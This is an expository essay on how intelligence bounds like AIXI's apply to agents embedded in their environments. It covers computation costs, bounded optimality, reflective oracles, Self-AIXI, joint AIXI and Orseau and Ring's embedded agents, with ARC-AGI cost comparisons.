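Omega is wary of exploitation and defects exactly when Rob's machine heats up. A tiny program that always cooperates keeps the machine cool and earns 2. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, including cooperating, so its machine heats up, Omega defects, and AIXItl earns 1. Over many games it learns, correctly, that it earns 1 whatever it does. As in the Precommitment game, AIXItl loses because its machine affects the world in a way it can't choose. If AIXItl were outside the game, it could submit the tiny program and earn 2.

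Omega's rule applies to every hot machine, so it doesn't target AIXItl. The rule is also an imperfect test of Rob's intentions. A robot busy with a harmless calculation would lose Omega's cooperation too, and one that had worked out the exploit before the game might stay cool and earn 3.

The HeatingUp game penalises computation only when Omega can detect the robot's heat. If AIXItl ran in a distant data centre and controlled Rob by radio, Omega would see a cool robot and cooperate, although the data centre would use just as much electricity. The penalty is also a fixed 1 point however much computation causes the heat, whereas an electricity bill grows with every step.

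This difference matters for AIXI's bound because a deduction for computation always lowers the score, while a signal such as heat can lower or raise it, depending on how the observer responds. An Omega that cooperated only with hot machines would give AIXItl at least 2 and the tiny program 1. With the original Omega, a hot robot faces an opponent that always defects, so no policy earns more than 1, while a cool robot faces one that always cooperates. The argument that deductions only reduce reward doesn't apply here, so AIXI's score in one of these situations doesn't limit what a program can earn in the other.

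### The best program for a given machine

One response is to drop the comparison with an agent whose thinking takes no time. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that theories of AI had set a standard that no machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, but working out which action that is takes time. Many AI designs aimed for the weaker standard of finding the action that would have been best when the calculation began. A chess program can meet that standard and still take $10^{50}$ times too long to move. An agent could also try to choose the most useful calculations for each decision, but that choice takes time too.

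Russell and Subramanian therefore compare programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and set of environments if no other program that runs on the machine has a higher average score in those environments. For example, the best program to install on Rob's machine in Botworld is bounded-optimal. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

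In tournament chess, the clock runs while a player thinks, so a program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but lose on time. Russell and Subramanian treat a program that is still thinking as one that has taken no action, so its delays become part of its policy. The clock depends only on what the player does and when. A deadline therefore fits into an ordinary environment, unlike an electricity bill, and AIXI's bound covers it. AIXI would still have the highest average score over such environments, because by definition it has an action ready in every cycle. A real machine can carry out only the policies of programs that finish in time.

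Russell and Subramanian work out the optimal program for simple agents, such as a machine that sorts letters and has to read each address before the next letter arrives. The program is a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. It runs them in turn, and when time is up it follows the best one that has finished. If the score falls by a fixed amount per unit of time, the optimal program contains only the procedure with the highest value of $q - ct$, as in the example with three programs.

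When there is a deadline, the best program depends on what the agent knows about it. Suppose three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is certain to come after 8 seconds, the slowest procedure is best and scores 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment within 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30 percent of the time and averages 0.21. The highest possible average is then 0.25, which the agent gets by running the 5-second procedure either alone or after the 2-second one.

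A program can also prepare for an unknown kind of time pressure by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. On a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well at every moment as the best program for the random deadline does on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine $k$ times as fast, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any other program does on the original machine. AIXItl's guarantee has a similar form, with a factor of about $2^l$ in place of $k$. But Russell and Subramanian say they would be satisfied with such a program only if $k$ were not enormous.

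### Games in which players pay to think

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends game theory in a similar way. Each player chooses a machine to play the game, and the payoffs depend on the machines' actions and complexity. Complexity may mean running time, memory, program size or the use of random numbers. A player's payoff may also depend on the complexity of the other machines, for instance in a game that rewards being faster than the opponent.

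In their first example, a single player sees a large odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer, however long the number is. But declining is better once working out the answer costs more than $1.

The player has to choose the machine before seeing the number. Otherwise, the best machine for a prime number would be one that prints "prime" without calculating anything. Halpern and Pass also assume that players know how much utility they would lose by running each machine, and that they lose none by working out which machine is best.

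Charging for computation can remove a game's equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. In Halpern and Pass's version, the winner gets 1 and the loser loses 1, and each player is then charged 1 for using a machine that always makes the same move or 2 for one that randomises.

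Neither player can randomise in equilibrium. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as any random mixture, and the game subtracts 1 less from the player's payoff for computing it. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium.

The same happens if randomising carries no penalty and the players are penalised only for computation beyond the first 10,000 steps. With $T$ coin tosses, a machine can produce only probabilities that are multiples of $1/2^T$, so it cannot produce exactly 1/3. It can come very close by tossing a coin twice, assigning a different move to each of three of the four results, and trying again if it gets the fourth. If it plays rock after 10,000 tosses without a decision, an opponent can gain only a tiny amount by switching to another machine.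 Halpern and Pass prove that when computation carries no penalty, an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many actions and finitely many kinds of private information, provided a program can compute the payoffs and probabilities.

Charging for computation can also create equilibria that are better for everyone. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and −3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets −5. Without a charge for computation, both players defect in every round in equilibrium. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

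Halpern and Pass then charge for memory. Tit for tat needs none, because each player sees the opponent's last move at the start of the round. The only way to gain against tit for tat is to defect in the last round, which requires counting rounds. If each round counts for $\delta$ times as much as the one before, defecting in the last round, $N$, gains $2\delta^N$. With 50 rounds and $\delta = 0.9$, this is about 0.01. If the charge for memory is at least that much, both players playing tit for tat is an equilibrium, and they cooperate throughout.

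Charging for computation can also protect an agent from prediction. In Death in Damascus, a predictor that knew the agent's program and random seed could foresee its coin toss. In Halpern and Pass's model of tennis, a server draws directions from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. A receiver with enough computing power could predict the sequence, but the charge for that computation would exceed the gain. In equilibrium, the receiver therefore doesn't try, and the server doesn't need true randomness for every serve.

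### Whether a best agent exists

On a machine with finite memory, such as Rob's, only finitely many programs fit, so some program is best whatever the charge for computation. If memory is unlimited, a charge for program length has the same effect. For example, if a task gives a reward of at most 1 and each bit of the program subtracts 0.001, any program longer than 1,000 bits ends with a negative total, which is worse than submitting nothing. That leaves finitely many programs to compare.

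Without such limits, there may be no best program. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved a speedup theorem, which states that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. This matters less when there is a fixed penalty of $c$ per step, because an agent that can earn at most 1 has no reason to attempt an input that it knows will take more than $1/c$ steps.

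Even if each price has a best program, no single program is best at every price, so none can fill AIXI's role. In the example with the three programs, the highest possible score falls from 1 at a price of zero to about 0.9 at one millionth, 0.59 at 0.001 and 0 at 0.1, and a different choice achieves it at each price. The upper bound varies with both the price and the machine.

Both theories also leave out the computation needed to find the best program. Halpern and Pass's players lose no utility for the work of choosing their machines, and Russell and Subramanian's designer solves the optimisation problem before the agent starts to run. Whoever selects the agent does this uncounted computation in the agent's place, much as AIXItl did when it chose Rob's program from outside Botworld.

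### Putting a cost into the score

Some ways of including computation in a practical measure of intelligence rank agents badly. Schaul and colleagues warn that giving agents unlimited time and then adjusting their rewards for the resources they used can favor "hyperactive" agents, which move very fast and at random. Suppose the score is reward per second. A careful agent that makes one move per second and earns 0.9 per move scores 0.9. An agent that makes a million random moves per second and earns 0.01 per move scores 10,000.

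They prefer to give each agent a fixed time budget and score it by its average reward per completed game. The agent may spend part of the budget on practice that doesn't count, and it decides when the evaluation begins. They also give less weight to environments that take long to compute, by adding the logarithm of an environment's running time to the length of its description.

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power consumption by its weighted average performance on a finite list of tasks. This ratio can be used to compare the same program on different hardware. If a neural network gives the same answers on a general-purpose processor, a graphics chip and a chip modelled on nerve cells, Perrier expects the watts per unit of intelligence to be highest on the general-purpose processor and lowest on the chip modelled on nerve cells. All three systems would have the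 same universal intelligence score.

However, ranking agents by this ratio has a weakness similar to that of ranking them by reward per second. A thermostat that uses 0.001 watts and scores 0.001 needs 1 watt per unit of intelligence, while a computer that uses 500 watts and scores 0.9 needs about 556. The thermostat therefore ranks higher, although it can do almost nothing. Subtracting a penalty for computation avoids this, because a program that earns almost no reward can't make up for it by using little computation. Perrier also derives a minimum energy requirement from the physics of erasing information, but the derivation assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how generally this holds.

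### Prices on current AI systems

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests for AI, disagrees with Legg and Hutter about efficiency. It counts efficiency as part of intelligence, and the chart on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* shows each system's score against its cost per task. Its newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), the score for each level is

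$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a person needed}}{\text{actions the AI needed}}\right)^2 ,$$

up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1 percent. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so thinking before a move is free. The score therefore depends only on actions, as in an ordinary environment, while the cost in dollars depends on how the system works.

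In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave both figures for OpenAI's model at several reasoning settings. In one set-up, the model kept only the notes it chose to carry forward. In the other, the software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests. Costs are in dollars for the whole test.

| Reasoning setting | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with reasoning preserved | Cost |
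|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 48,090 | 98.4% | 19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 40,705 | 99.9% | 18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 37,317 | 98.4% | 18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 26,098 | 98.6% | 17,332 |

More reasoning made the test cheaper because the model solved the games in fewer actions, so it needed fewer calls and less text in total. With notes only, the maximum setting had the highest score and the lowest cost, so it is the best of the four however much a percentage point is worth. With its reasoning preserved, the model scored 1.3 percentage points higher at the high setting than at the maximum, but the test cost $1,485 more. The high setting is therefore better only if a percentage point is worth more than about $1,140.

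Costs have also fallen quickly. In May 2026, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent at a cost of around 10,000 dollars. That is about 23,000 dollars per percentage point, compared with about 420 dollars for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting with notes only. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with a special set-up. Once several systems solve every game efficiently, they can still be compared by cost, though no longer by score.

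Extra computation sometimes adds little to scores on older tests in the series. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at both the high and maximum reasoning settings. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the maximum setting raised the score from 88.3 to 90.4 percent. If the maximum setting uses more computation, any charge for computation makes the high setting the better choice on ARC-AGI-1.

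A much smaller system shows the same kind of trade-off as the example with the three programs. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that learned only from ARC puzzles. One version took about 17 minutes on a single graphics chip, including training, and solved about 44 percent of the public test. Another took a little over four hours and solved about 76 percent. The extra time gained roughly 8 or 9 percentage points per hour, so the slower version is better if the penalty for an hour on the chip is smaller than that.

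Developers can also penalise computation during training by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's written reasoning. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, a method that takes 500 tokens and is right 70 percent of the time scores 0.65 on average. One that takes 4,000 tokens and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.5, so training favours the shorter method.

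Because tokens are part of the model's output, we can count them as actions. A penalty on tokens therefore depends only on actions, so AIXI's upper bound still applies. AIXI wouldn't need to write down any reasoning, so it would be penalized only for the tokens in its answer. The penalty also doesn't measure the computation used to produce each token. Two models that write the same text receive the same penalty, even if one uses a hundred times as much electricity.

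## Ideal agents rebuilt as part of their environment

AIXI and AIXItl lose reward in some games because their models leave out facts about themselves. Another machine may predict them, their program may be stored in memory that others can read, and their calculations may heat the room. Researchers have redesigned the ideal agent to account for some of these facts. If one of the new agents has the highest possible score over a class of environments that includes those games, the intelligence of embedded agents would again have an upper bound.

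### When the environment contains a second AIXI

AIXI's guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An environment that contains a second AIXI is not among them. If two AIXIs play rock-paper-scissors, each faces an environment that it considers impossible, and no theorem guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies for a player who is unsure which strategy in the class the opponent is using. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recall a small class that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described in 1993 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some round, or until either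 player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent follows, some strategy in the class is a best reply.

Finding a class that contains every computable strategy is much harder. Adding the first player's best reply to the computable strategies gives the second player one more possible opponent to consider, which may change the second player's best reply. Adding that reply may change the first player's, and so on. A solution has to be a fixed point, meaning a class that already contains the best replies to beliefs about its own members.

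### Reflective oracles

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein built such a class. They gave every machine access to a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced the year before. It answers questions about the outputs of machines that may themselves consult it. A question names a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with a probability above $p$. For a machine that always halts with output 0 or 1, the oracle answers

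$$\begin{cases} \text{yes} & \text{if } P(T^O(x) = 1) > p,\\ \text{no} & \text{if } P(T^O(x) = 1) < p,\\ \text{either, possibly at random} & \text{if } P(T^O(x) = 1) = p, \end{cases}$$

where $T^O$ is the machine $T$ with access to the same oracle $O$.

The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a machine that asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The only consistent oracle answers this question by tossing a fair coin. The machine then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

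Some machines run forever without output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle then behaves as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5, so it doesn't solve the halting problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

### AIXI with a reflective oracle

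Reflective AIXI expands AIXI's set of hypotheses to include every environment that a machine with the oracle can produce. To choose between two actions, it queries the oracle about a machine that compares their expected rewards. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent then acts at random. Reflective AIXI is therefore itself a machine with the oracle, so its hypotheses include an environment that contains a second reflective AIXI.

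Wyeth and colleagues prove that if such players repeat a known game forever, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing only their own strategy. If the players don't know the game, the proof requires them to use Thompson sampling. With a limit-computable oracle, the players' strategies are limit computable too. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI, and that it yields an algorithm for approximating reflective AIXI that can be stopped at any time. However, nobody running the algorithm can tell how close the approximation is.

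The random answers help in Death in Damascus, where a deterministic agent earns 0 against a predictor who reads its policy. Suppose reflective AIXI knows that Death is exactly as likely as it is to choose each city, and that only this round matters. If it favoured one city, it would expect Death to be more likely to go there and would always choose the other, which is a contradiction. So it must go to each city half the time, which earns it 5 on average, the maximum.

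The same reasoning makes reflective AIXI lose reward in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. The transparent box holds 5, and the predictor puts 10 in the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. If reflective AIXI knows this rule, it always two-boxes and gets 5, while an agent that compares whole policies, such as Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent, would get 10.

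Reflective AIXI may do better if it doesn't know the rule. Suppose it has always one-boxed and found the box full. Its experience fits both the true rule and a simpler program that fills the box whenever the agent one-boxes. Let the simpler program have a share $w$ of the weight. Under the true rule, the predictor expects one-boxing, so a sudden switch to two-boxing would pay 15. Under the simpler program it would pay 5. Ignoring the value of experimenting, the agent continues to one-box if

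$$10 > 5w + 15(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ must be above one half. A true hypothesis can therefore make the agent poorer, which can't happen on average in ordinary environments.

Being able to predict an equally capable agent also isn't enough to produce cooperation. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma with known rules, two reflective AIXIs both defect and get a payoff of 1 each, while two proof-searching FairBots cooperate and get 3 each.

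The proof of AIXI's bound also applies to reflective AIXI, because each environment in the larger class still responds only to the history. No policy has a higher average score over that class than reflective AIXI. The class includes an environment in which Death predicts reflective AIXI, but Death predicts reflective AIXI there even when another agent is playing. An environment that predicts whichever agent is playing still depends on that agent's policy, so the bound can't be used to rank agents in it.

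### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans all its future actions at every step and assumes that it will carry them out. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, describe an agent that predicts its future actions instead. Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies it might be following. It updates $\zeta$ by observing its own actions, and it chooses

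$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a),$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent thus plans only one step ahead. But each choice is at least as good as the behaviour it predicted, and $\zeta$ can learn to predict these improvements, which then become the starting point for further ones.

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace computationally intensive planning with learning, as successful game-playing programs such as MuZero partly do. They also tested a computable approximation of Self-AIXI against a similar approximation of AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

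Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's under two main assumptions. The agent's own policy must be among the policies in $\zeta$, and the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that taking an action it would not normally take must not increase its losses much. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles can satisfy the first assumption. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the second would hold except in exotic cases.

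An example in Wyeth (2025), *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, shows how Self-AIXI can fail. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It can swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If arriving is worth 1, staying 0.4 and drowning 0, an agent that plans ahead expects 1 from jumping in, because it can decide now to swim. If Self-AIXI assigns a probability of only 0.3 to swimming after a jump, it expects 0.3 from jumping and stays where it is. It would certainly choose to swim once in the water, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

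In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google proved that this kind of failure can occur. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even if its hypotheses include the true environment and its own policy. The proof uses the dogmatic priors that make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. Since Self-AIXI plans one step ahead, the theorem disproves the conjecture.

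Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it is still a Cartesian agent. At best it matches AIXI's bound, and it gives no new bound for games with predictors or code readers.

### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI removes this separation most directly. It treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies universal prediction to all of it. It evaluates an action by predicting the percepts that usually follow when that action comes next in the sequence.

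Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, one in which it goes left 90 percent of the time and one in which it goes left 10 percent of the time. When it considers going left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and when it considers going right, that weight falls to 0.1. AIXI would leave both hypotheses at 0.5 in either case. In a game against a copy of itself, joint AIXI can take its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

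Joint AIXI's hypotheses are simpler to compute than joint AIXI itself, so they can't fully represent the process that produces its actions. Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about these actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

They consider an extremely simple environment in which every percept is a copy of the action the agent has just taken. There are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. AIXI's mixture includes this environment. If the environment has weight $2^{-10}$, the mixture gives the correct sequence of percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024 however long the sequence becomes, so its predictions must become accurate. But for some incomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never converges on the copying rule, and again and again it gives the correct percept a probability below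 some fixed number less than 1. These probabilities multiply, so the probability of the whole sequence of percepts falls to zero.

Wyeth and Hutter find that a small correction is enough in this case. The probabilities in a universal mixture add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop printing. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum:

$$\hat\xi(e \mid h) = \frac{\xi(e \mid h)}{\sum_{e'} \xi(e' \mid h)} .$$

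After normalisation, joint AIXI's mixture learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The original mixture must therefore have lost probability to programs that stop, not to the wrong percept. For example, if it gives 0.6 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to no further output, normalisation raises the correct percept to about 0.998. It is an open problem whether normalisation also works for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it unlikely.

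They also caution that the negative result may not affect the agent itself, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce a sequence that it predicts poorly. For example, if it always took action 1 in the copying environment, its experience would be a constant string of ones, which is easy to predict. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI learns to act well in reasonable environments, or that it doesn't.

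Even if it does, joint AIXI would not inherit AIXI's bound, because the proof requires fixed weights and its weights change with each action. Joint AIXI maximises expected reward according to its own predictions, which is not the same as its average score over a fixed list of environments.

### An agent that can lose control of its actions

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI combines these ideas by predicting actions and percepts as one sequence, using a reflective oracle, and planning one step ahead. The oracle lets the agent include its own policy among its hypotheses, so its actions no longer come from a source it can't predict. Wyeth also finds that, with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture assigns the same probabilities as a pair of separate mixtures like Self-AIXI's, up to a constant factor. Either agent can therefore learn from experience whether its actions and environment are connected.

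One-step planning is useful when the agent can't rely on its hardware. Wyeth discusses a robot that cleans up after a nuclear accident, an example that Samuel Alexander suggested. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 10 for cleaning a room, loses 10 if it drives into the wall, and earns 0 outside. If radiation makes it hit the wall 80 percent of the time, entering the room yields $-6$ on average. AIXI plans to drive properly, expects 10, and goes back in each time. Self-reflective AIXI predicts what it will actually do in the room, so it can learn from experience to stay out.

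Wyeth considers Soares's HeatingUp game a poor example and uses a similar case to improve on it. An approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations its hardware runs will learn how they affect its environment, and one without that control can still learn to predict that it will heat up. The real problem arises when overheating changes AIXI's decisions, because AIXI plans its decisions and never predicts them.

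The robot does well because it doubts that it will carry out its plans, but the same doubt keeps the swimmer on the island. Wyeth tried to resolve this conflict with a theorem that an agent that trusts its own future choices enough would act almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The gap in the proof concerns what the agent expects from actions it doesn't normally take.

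Wyeth also gives up on applying AIXI's theory directly to agents with limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power has no use for a calculator or notes on paper, so we can't infer from its behaviour when a limited agent should use them. Taking the limit of ever more powerful agents might give different results depending on whether the agent's power or its environment's grows faster. Reflective AIXI has the same limitation, which Wyeth and Hutter call serious because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

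### One program for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent considers hypotheses they call universes, each of which is a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. In the single-round version of Newcomb's problem, AIXI has no hypothesis in which a common cause produces both its choice and the prediction. A universe can compute the agent's decision procedure once and use the result for both.

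Such universes get a high weight because they are simple. Suppose that an agent and its opponent each take 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated programs would need about 2,000 bits, but a universe with two copies of the same program might need only 1,020. Its weight is then $2^{980}$ times higher than if it had to describe the two separately. Meulemans and colleagues measure this saving, roughly, as

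$$K(\text{agent}) + K(\text{environment}) - K(\text{universe}),$$

and prove that it can be arbitrarily large, whichever universal machine sets the weights. An agent with such a prior therefore expects similar agents to behave similarly.

The agent chooses the action that would be the best news, as evidential decision theory recommends. If it is sure that its opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an exact copy in the same situation, it expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. It would also one-box in a single round of Newcomb's problem if it gave enough weight to universes with a common cause. But it shares evidential decision theory's weakness in the toxoplasmosis problem, where refusing to pet the kitten is good news but has no benefit.

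Either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, can include the agent itself in its hypotheses. The inductor is a mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. Such a mixture provably exists, though it may not be unique. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't redistribute the probability of programs that never stop. However, it requires all agents to share one prior and limits the number of queries programs can make per step. The agent therefore can't plan exactly over an infinite future, but it plans further ahead and more precisely as time goes on.

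With either device, groups of these agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does approximately the best it can according to its own beliefs. Their predictions become accurate for what happens, but not necessarily for actions they never try. Treating actions as evidence can make this worse. An agent may believe that any departure from its habits would be evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards, so it never departs from them and never corrects the belief.

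The agent is also optimal in a narrower sense than the word "embedded" suggests. It turns its beliefs into probabilities for the next percept, given the history and the next action, and then follows the best policy for the ordinary environment those probabilities define. Two programs with the same policy get the same value, whatever their code or running time, so the calculation leaves out an electricity bill that depends on the program.

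### The best program for a world that runs it

Orseau and Ring went much further in 2012. In their theory, the agent is a string of bits in the environment, and the environment does all the computing. They reach this model in stages.

The first stage combines Legg and Hutter's average over environments with Russell's limits on time and memory, and lets the agent choose its own successor at each step. The next stage moves the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines which program comes next, and may change or delete it. A separate machine, which may have unlimited computing power, still runs the agent's code. In the last stage, the environment runs the code as well.

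Actions and percepts then no longer need separate symbols, since both are just changes to the contents of the environment. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ the contents of its part of the environment at step $t$. Let $\rho$ give the probability of each next state, $u$ the value of a history, and $\gamma_t$ the weight of step $t$, with all the weights adding up to 1. The best agent is

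$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \,:\, \text{length} \le l} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

AIXI chooses an action at every step, so its formula takes a maximum at each one. The formula for an embedded agent takes only one maximum, over the initial program, because the environment then determines everything, including what the agent computes. Orseau and Ring say that the only real choice belongs to whoever writes the initial program, and that the programmers are themselves part of the environment.

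The limit $l$ applies only to the initial program, which may grow later if the environment allows it. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. With it, there are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ programs to compare (2,047 for $l = 10$, counting the empty one). One of them must have the highest value, so embedded agents have a maximum value by definition. It may be impossible to work out which program is best, but that program is finite and its own world can run it, unlike AIXI, which can't run anywhere.

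This maximum covers every kind of environment where AIXI had trouble. In the Precommitment game, Rob's registers are the initial program and Omega's inspection is part of $\rho$, so the formula for the best program to install on Rob's machine is a special case of it. A world can also simulate the agent, search for proofs about its code, overheat it or switch it off. If electricity costs money, $u$ can subtract the bill. Two programs that would give the same answers in different amounts of time are different bit strings, so their values may differ.

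The definition also doesn't require a theory of self-reference. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by comparing the results of all the programs. The best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better in its world.

### Whether the definition assumes too little

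Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. But they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence, because they think it makes too few assumptions.

For any program $p$ of at most $l$ bits, $\rho$ and $u$ can describe a world that gives value 1 if the initial program is $p$ and 0 otherwise. In this world $p$ is the best agent, even if it does nothing. We therefore can't learn anything from the definition alone about what a good agent is like.

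One of Orseau and Ring's examples shows the same thing in a less artificial world. Their agent lives in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules that depend on their neighbours. The agent is the starting pattern in a small square, and it earns 1 for each step in which a part called its "heart" survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive and destroy the heart, so the agent may need to detect and avoid them. But if the heart is a two-by-two block of switched-on cells and the rest of the grid is empty, the block never changes, and the agent gets the highest possible score with no intelligence.

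AIXI's theory also depends heavily on the weights that the universal machine sets. Once the weights are fixed, however, AIXI's formula describes how to eliminate hypotheses, average over the rest and plan. We can also prove that AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, as long as the true environment is among its hypotheses. Nobody has derived a comparable method or guarantee from Orseau and Ring's formula, even for a fixed $\rho$.

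Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they lack insight into $\rho$, the universe we live in. They suggest using either a universal mixture, adjusted for what we know, or an accurate model of the real world. They also concede that, for specialised AI, Russell's definition makes it easier to reason about what the agent does. Russell and Subramanian could work out the best program for a letter-sorting machine because they had specified the machine, the task and the deadlines. A designer who used Orseau and Ring's formula would have to supply the same details.

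*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) similarly treats the agent as an algorithm simulated by a universal environment. It measures complexity using that environment as the reference machine. This removes the arbitrary choice of machine that affects AIXI's bound, but only for someone who already knows which environment the agent is in.

The complaint is therefore fair if we want a theory of how intelligent agents work. It is a weaker objection to the claim that embedded agents have an upper bound, because a bound requires only a set of programs and a way to score them. But the maximum depends on the length limit, the world and the way of valuing histories, and no single program is guaranteed to reach it in every case.

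### What each bound ranges over

The table compares what is known about each agent's optimality. The last column shows whether the comparison includes environments that can treat two programs with the same policy differently.

| Agent | What it is best among | Where | Implementation-dependent environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All policies | On average over ordinary computable environments | No |
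| Reflective AIXI | All policies | On average over ordinary environments that machines with the oracle can produce | No |
| Self-AIXI | Approaches AIXI's score, under assumptions that can fail | The environments in its mixture | No |
| Joint AIXI | All policies | According to its own predictions, which are not an average with fixed weights | No |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Single actions, given what it expects to do later | According to its own predictions | Only in part: it can learn that its hardware changes its actions |
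| Meulemans and colleagues' agent, with unlimited planning | All policies | According to its own beliefs about universes | No |
| Orseau and Ring's best program | All initial programs of at most $l$ bits | In a given world, or a weighted mixture of worlds, that runs the program | Yes |

Every agent in the table except the last needs an incomputable mixture or an oracle to choose its actions, at least in its universal form. Penalizing each step of computation therefore raises the same difficulty for these agents as for AIXI. Orseau and Ring avoid this difficulty because their agent can use only the computation that its world provides.

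## What these cases imply for the ceilings of real systems

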